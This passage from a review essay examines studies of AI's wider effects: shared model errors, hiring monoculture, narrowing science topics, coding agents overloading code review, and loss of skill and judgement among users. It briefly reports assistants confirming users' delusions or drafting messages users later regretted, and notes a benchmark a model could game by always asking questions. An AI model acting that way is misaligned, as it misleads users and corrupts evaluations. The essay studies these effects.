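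Two answers that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that scrambled versions of the same answers could explain, so that only the order of the text counted. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs by this measure to 0.086 among the most different. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

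The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. A maintainer who has three models review each patch may therefore get much less protection than three independent reviewers would provide, even if different developers built the models.

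Two other studies from 2026 report large overlaps in models' errors, but both results could have explanations other than shared mistaken beliefs. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. If the models erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is close to chance. However, the overlap may arise because questions about obscure scripts are hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Because the outcome is the same for every model, this definition creates correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50%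 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

### Hiring with similar models

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced part of the similarity to a stage of training. They tested two versions of ten open models from different providers. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the finished version had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two candidates, and it chose one to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age.

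Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, but it also increased the share of candidates rejected by every model, from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, whose callback rate fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

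Not all of the rise to 17.3% is harmful. One of the two candidates has to lose each time, so ten perfect judges who always agreed would exclude about half of the candidates. That doesn't explain the age penalty, which changed with the graduation date while the qualifications stayed the same. In the one family of models whose intermediate versions were available, the same training step brought most of the improvement in judging qualifications and most of the added age bias, so a developer couldn't skip it without losing most of that improvement.

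*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real applicants, though for an older kind of system. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants by how they play a set of online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. Its average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the ten decisions were independent, about 0.02% of people would be rejected every time. This estimate assumes that people who apply ten times choose average positions, which may not be true.

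Some of the overlap is mechanical, because 42 of the models screened for more than one company and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated that if everyone had applied everywhere, each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. To bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, applicants would each need to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

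For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of total rejection was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The contrast probably exaggerates the software's effect, because the experiment's applicants were fictitious and built to be comparable, which gave employers fewer real differences to agree about. The pymetrics records also don't show which rejections were mistakes.

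### When uniformity helps

If no system makes errors, uniformity does no harm and the ratio is undefined. Choosing between one good system and several worse ones is harder. Suppose three companies could all use the same system, with a 1% error rate, or three different systems, each with a 10% error rate.

| Arrangement | Fails a person who tries one company | Fails a person who tries all three |
|---|---|---|
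| One shared system | 1% | 1% |
| Three systems, independent errors | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three systems, ratio of 20 | 10% | 2% |

Variety is better only when people can try again and the errors are close to independent. Given the findings on language models, the last row is more realistic than the middle one.

Hiring brings a further complication because jobs are scarce. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank applicants for one job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen people at random. But employers move down their lists when their first choice goes elsewhere, and a second simulation allowed this, with 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they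 liked better, because the favourites had many offers to choose from. Under the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, whereas random hiring multiplied it by seven. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.

Among the arrangements using language models, employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used some company's latest model. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

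In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a philosophical assessment focused on hiring, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. The second simulation gives some support to that doubt where the number of jobs is fixed, since somebody fills each vacancy whichever model ranks the applicants. The simulation doesn't support it for speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where helping one person doesn't require turning another away.

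### Range of topics in science

Variety can also matter when nobody is failing. A thousand scientists who each choose a promising topic may all choose the same one. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify AI use from titles and abstracts, and it flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%.

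Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a point $p_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from a field, found the centre $c$ of each group, and took the distance to its farthest paper:

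$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert.$$

After 1,000 repetitions, the median range for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for non-AI papers. The AI papers also clustered more within their range, which matters because the range depends on the farthest paper, and that paper could be an outlier. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, a sign that many groups were working on a popular subject without building on each other's results.

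Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, which is stronger than their comparison allows. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI against science without it. Even if AI papers cover fewer topics, the overall range shrinks only if scientists drop other subjects to do AI work, and the study doesn't show what they would have studied otherwise. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts describe similar methods. The gap in individual output may reflect productive scientists adopting new tools sooner, although it persisted when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied also predates language models, and their results for recent years are preliminary.

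The most likely explanation Hao and colleagues found for the clustering was that AI work gathers where data is plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI work it attracted. They note that some crowding is useful, because overlapping studies can check one another's results and turn a finding into something practical. Questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena first began, are most at risk of neglect.

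## Coding agents in use: effects on reviewers, projects and finished software

Software projects record nearly every step between an agent's first line of code and a finished product. On GitHub, developers save their changes in small bundles called commits and group the commits into pull requests. Someone then decides whether to merge each pull request into the repository, the shared store of the project's code. The maintainers periodically package the repository as a release, the version people install. Researchers can count the output at each step and see how it changes once developers start using AI.

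### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public data and Microsoft's internal records to work out when each of more than 100,000 GitHub developers began using three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Asynchronous agents, such as the remote version of OpenAI's Codex, take on a task alone and return a pull request.

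They compared each developer with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a developer active at the same time might have been using AI privately. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and its last column adds the three effects together.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
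| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

On these figures, a developer with all three kinds of tool makes 180% more commits but publishes only 30% more releases. No single group of developers showed the combined effect, since the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from later adopters. The releases row has no entry for asynchronous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. But the gap is nearly as wide without those agents, with commits up 145% and releases up 30%.

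The line counts deserve the least weight. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents tend to write wordier code, so the 17-fold rise in lines overstates the growth in software. Wordiness is a weaker explanation for the gap between pull requests and releases, because neither is measured in lines.

The rise in releases also depends heavily on one tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's own synchronous agent and for Codex were 1% and 0%, although Codex users made 94% more commits. The difference may be due to the users rather than the tools, since Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code, which people mostly run by typing commands, attracts more sophisticated programmers.

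Their explanation for the shrinking effect is that each step combines the output of the step before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and it would be 0 if the two were useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose the output of the earlier step, $X$, and human effort, $H$, both start at 1 and carry equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output $Y$ of the next step is

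$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If human effort stays the same, doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by 21%, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26%. The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting this kind of model to the effects in the table, so it isn't separate evidence for the explanation. Evidence about what the humans were doing has to come from studies of review.

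Developers can also release software that nobody wants, so Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications had risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, a little on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience.

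The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The figures are also totals for whole marketplaces with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI's effect than the developer figures. The marketplace totals leave out software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses.

### A company that aimed to double its pull requests

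*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such business, a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so the paper treats the company's results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

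Their records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The April figure, ten months after the announcement, is 2.09 times the baseline.

Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in a group's outcomes after it adopts something and subtracts the change over the same months in a group that didn't adopt it. The result is the effect of adoption if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

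He and colleagues' main estimate with this method is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause, so they trust the direction of the later gain more than its size. When they estimated one average effect for all the months after adoption, comparing adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, the gain shrank to between 14% and 18% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. They argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time. The doubling is still much more certain than how much of it AI caused.

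The records show no sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, but nobody could tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

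Between July 2025 and April 2026, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only by a factor of 1.7, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19.

Whether these gains will keep growing depends partly on what causes them. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In another study, He and colleagues found jumps after three model releases, but they found one just as large after a fake release date in August. Use of AI was climbing throughout the company they studied, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point. The jump that Demirer and colleagues found could have a similar explanation, since their early users had also had more practice by November.

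### Who reads the extra code

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level because it had more active developers and they were more productive. The number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Like the three agents that shared one reviewer in the earlier example, the developers sent more work to people whose hours hadn't increased.

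Reviewers coped with the volume of code by reading less of it. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

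The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because the total grew too. At the start, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, the company was handling about 310 for every 100 it had handled at the start. Of those 310, 32%, or about 99, had no human review, nearly as many as the original total.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports milder effects in a wider sample, the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after agents arrived. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments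 per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

Human review looks even scarcer in two studies of open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that agents submitted to popular repositories. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72% of the comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

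Maintainers can read a change carefully without commenting on it, so these records overstate how much code nobody looked at. They are better evidence that discussion of code is disappearing. Contributors learn from review comments, and later readers use them to understand why the code is the way it is, so both lose something when maintainers approve changes silently.

### AI reviewers

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, an AI code review tool that GitHub introduced in February 2025. It comments on a pull request within minutes, and a human maintainer still decides whether to accept it. Using difference-in-differences on 3,937 repositories written mainly in Python, they compared 689 maintainers who began to receive the tool's help with maintainers who hadn't yet received any.

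The maintainers with AI help reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each one drew about 14% more review comments. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool adds to the maintenance burden by encouraging people to submit more. That may be true, but they counted reviews, not hours. If the tool has already caught the simple mistakes, a maintainer could review 10% more pull requests without working longer. Maintainers also choose when to turn the tool on, and might do so as their queue starts to grow.

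Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the level in the comparison group, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these automated accounts followed fixed rules to do chores, such as updating the outside code a project uses, and were not AI agents. AI agents' accounts sent only 1.7% of all pull requests.

When Copilot reviewed pull requests from people, they had a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment than pull requests it hadn't reviewed. When it reviewed pull requests from automated accounts, the chance was 21% lower. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI review helps with human work and not with automated work. But they compared both groups with all the pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, whoever sent them, and pull requests from automated accounts may take longer to merge with or without Copilot.

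### After the merge

At He and colleagues' company, there was little sign of the extra faults one would expect from more code with less human attention. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

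A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become less demanding. Reversals are more informative because they happen after the merge, but a fault leads to a reversal only if someone notices it and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. He et al. treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their figures would not have shown slow damage, such as code that nobody can safely change a year later.

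Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked for that kind of damage in open-source projects. They used difference-in-differences to compare repositories that had adopted coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar ones that hadn't. Agents were the first visible AI tool in 401 of the adopting repositories. In another 117, developers had already used code editors with built-in AI.

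| Average change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | AI editors came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The complexity score rises as code becomes harder for a person to follow. It went up in both groups, but output rose only where agents were new. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that projects already using AI editors take on extra maintenance work without gaining much speed.

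The estimates in the second column are uncertain, however. They come from 117 repositories and 73 comparison repositories, and the 3% rise in commits is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The 19% rise in warnings could also be chance. Complexity in this group had already risen two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. The increases in the first column are better supported.

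*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) was more favourable to agents. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and checked how often each group's had introduced a bug. The agents' rate was similar to or lower than people's, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

The two findings are compatible, because a change can work perfectly and still make the next change harder, and because somebody has already judged merged pull requests good enough. Both studies use data that ends in November 2025, before developers had much experience with the models behind the steepest growth at He and colleagues' company.

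### Pull requests that maintainers didn't want

Open-source projects usually let anyone propose changes, so they have less control over the pace of submissions than a company, which can tell its developers to slow down. Maintainers have begun to complain about "AI slop", their name for low-value AI output that arrives in bulk. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose title or label included terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", and found 1,786 after removing 173 false matches.

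Before autumn 2025, maintainers flagged at most a handful of pull requests in most months. The monthly number reached 50 in October 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026, with 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data ends. Only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests were merged, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 14% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 2%.

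The merge rate of 0.6% is low mostly because Raskin and colleagues sampled pull requests that maintainers had labeled as slop, and maintainers have little reason to use that label for a pull request they intend to accept. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted agents' pull requests regardless of what maintainers thought of them, and found that maintainers had merged 7,293 of 9,428, or 77%. The rate ranged from 38% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, to 90% for Codex. That count includes pull requests from agents run by a project's own developers, who know what the project needs.

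The disclosure figure needs similar care, because some of the flagged authors may not have used AI. In 117 cases, the only reason maintainers gave was "Looks AI to me". Still, few authors protested, and a project that asks people to declare their AI use can't rely on the answers.

A test suite would have helped little with the other problems maintainers cited. They cited a failed build 42 times. They called 92 pull requests pointless and said 76 duplicated others still open. They said 46 tried to fix problems that never occur or add features nobody had discussed. Raskin and colleagues count 439 cases in which maintainers gave no reason, about a quarter of the total, although they write that this happened in most cases.

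Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's *transformers* and the Python tool *click*, account for 42% of the sample. Other repositories may have received unwanted pull requests too, because maintainers can close them without using any of the search terms. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their total as a minimum. The growth may also partly reflect the spread of the word "slop". They also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues that doesn't depend on labels. It found that pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell, especially for one-time contributors.

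Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout had overtaken code quality as the main worry.

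The survey puts careful patches written with AI in the same category as careless ones that nobody checked, so its figure of a quarter is not an estimate of the share that wastes maintainers' time. It also records impressions from a small group, and people with bad review queues may have been more likely to answer. The more useful finding is that large projects reported the most slop and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though more contributors might be expected to mean more reviewers to share the load.

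### How things improved at curl

The problem can ease. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said AI slop reports of security flaws were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, Help Net Security reports, he said it had "stopped getting AI slop security reports". Instead, it was getting a growing number of good reports, almost all produced with the help of AI.

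Part of the reason may be that curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026, as Xu and colleagues note, after a flood of weak reports had taken up its maintainers' time. That removed one reason to send in a report without checking it. But models were also improving over the same months, and one project's experience isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Security reports also suit AI better than pull requests do, because a reporter can often demonstrate a flaw by making the program fail, while no demonstration can settle whether a project wants a new feature. So curl is good evidence that AI-assisted contributions can become valuable to maintainers, but projects whose queues are full of pointless features may wait longer for the same improvement.

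### Limits on pull requests

In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with exemptions for people the maintainers trust.

A limit on pull requests per person would stop the worst offenders, one of whom opened 52 of those in Raskin and colleagues' sample, but it would reduce the total much less. The sample had 1,074 authors, and the median author sent one pull request. If each had sent only one across all the projects, 60% of the flagged pull requests would still have arrived. Most of the trouble comes from many people each sending one or a few, perhaps out of curiosity, to improve a profile or in a sincere attempt to help.

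Some projects deal with that more strictly, by restricting who can send code at all. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes five projects that do this while their own maintainers use AI heavily. OpenAI's Codex project accepts outside code only by invitation. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests, though it still welcomes bug reports, testing and technical discussion. Ghostty, a terminal program, lets new contributors submit code only after a maintainer has vouched for them.

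Robles and German argue that these rules are a response to the effort of reviewing contributions, not a judgement on AI-written code. Once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to fix it can take less effort than reviewing a stranger's fix, whether or not the stranger used AI. An outsider can then help most by describing the problem clearly.

Newcomers lose out first, because review has been how they learn a project's conventions and how maintainers find out whom they can trust with more responsibility. If newcomers need an invitation to start, maintainers may favour people who resemble those they already know. Users also lose the option of building a feature that the maintainers consider unimportant and offering it to the project.

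Automatic filters can have the same effect without anyone deciding to close the project. A program used on *transformers* flags contributors for signs such as a new GitHub account, which a student making her first contribution would also have. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, so limits may be shutting people out just as more of them can take part.

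Robles and German don't recommend that closed projects reopen, because that would bring back the review burden. They want projects to plan how they will find future maintainers. They base their argument on reasoning and a few examples from the 209 projects whose AI policies they analysed. Nobody has yet measured whether closed projects run short of maintainers. Comparing them with similar projects that stayed open could show this, but it would take years.

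Until then, the usual counts will tend to make a project look better if it stops accepting outside code. Such a project may well merge more useful patches per week, since its maintainers can spend their time on changes they already understand. The harm would appear only when a maintainer leaves and no one else has learned how the code works.

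## Measuring effects on the skill and judgement of the people who use agents

A coding agent can pass every test while the programmer who uses it forgets how to debug, or never learns. The task score measures what she and the agent produce together, so it doesn't show whether she could have done the work alone. That ability matters when the agent is unavailable or makes a mistake that she has to catch.

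Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the immediate output as $Y$ and the person's unaided ability before and after a period of use as $K_0$ and $K_1$. The change in ability is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0.$$

$Y$ and $\Delta K$ can move in opposite directions, so measuring $Y$ alone can miss a loss of skill. Fan cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who had a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam.

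### Scoring how an assistant treats its user

The cheapest approach is to test the model without human participants. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future through deliberate action. They score chat assistants on six behaviours that they think support it. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and an automatic filter kept 500. The table gives average scores for 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

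| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 81.4% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% | Llama 4 Scout, 66.9% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 85.3% |
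| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.5% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1, 62.0% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 93.5% |

The judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each answer at 10 points and deducts points for faults on a list. For Encourage Learning, it deducts 7 points for giving the full answer, 5 for offering a method that takes no thought, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. One imaginary student wanted help working out why a statistic kept falling as she added variables to her analysis. Claude 3 Haiku simply explained why, and its deductions came to 18 points, so it scored the minimum of 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she add random variables and watch what happened, and it scored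 10.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall average, 54.6%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (53.4%) and GPT-5 (Thinking) (52.7%). OpenAI's o3-mini came last with 18.2%. But the order depends on weighting all six behaviours equally. Without Maintain Social Boundaries, GPT-5 (Thinking) would come first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth. Some people would leave that behaviour out because they don't accept that a close relationship with a chatbot reduces anyone's agency.

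The judge, o3, seems fairly reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual human raters averaged 0.32 with the rest of their group. Three other judge models ranked the assistants in nearly the same order.

So the scores are a reasonable record of how the models answered, but they don't show whether anyone's ability changed. They would also be easy to game. Every prompt in the test of clarifying questions leaves out crucial information, so a model that always asked a question could score well while annoying users who had given enough detail. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against using the scores as targets.

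### Trials of unaided skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, instead tested 52 software developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that juggle several tasks at once. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mainly on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

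According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as 17%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person most needs to check an agent's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

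Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
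| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows learned at least about as much as the developers without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, and people who are keen to understand a library may both ask more questions and do better on a quiz. The groups are also tiny. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much anyone would remember a month later.

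Results from other trials are mixed. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved results at first, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. By contrast, Fan cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes of 211 people, in which those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests than those without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

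The most likely explanation is that people learn when they keep doing the thinking themselves. Fan points out that no trial has tested this directly, because researchers can assign people a tutor that gives hints, but researchers can't make people think about the hints.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

An hour-long trial can't show whether professionals lose a skill they already have. Some of the best evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Although the software isn't an agent, doctors can come to rely on it much as they would on one.

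*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the software. The study did not randomise the procedures, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

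A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

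| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group's unaided performance. They suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary, since those doctors were still using the software on some patients when they worked without it on others. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the software, because they found no more polyps with it than without it.

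The less experienced doctors did benefit from the software, which makes them the better test of dependence. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep checking how doctors perform unaided, though it is too uncertain to estimate how much skill doctors might lose.

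### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

People can also hand over their judgement, which a quiz on a programming library wouldn't detect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, using data that outsiders can't see.

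Under their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy before nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

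A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counts as severe potential for distorting beliefs.

That was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting either value judgements or actions was rarer, but each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, the three kinds together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in below 1% of those about software development.

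Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice won't tell the chatbot.

The ratings are approximate. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

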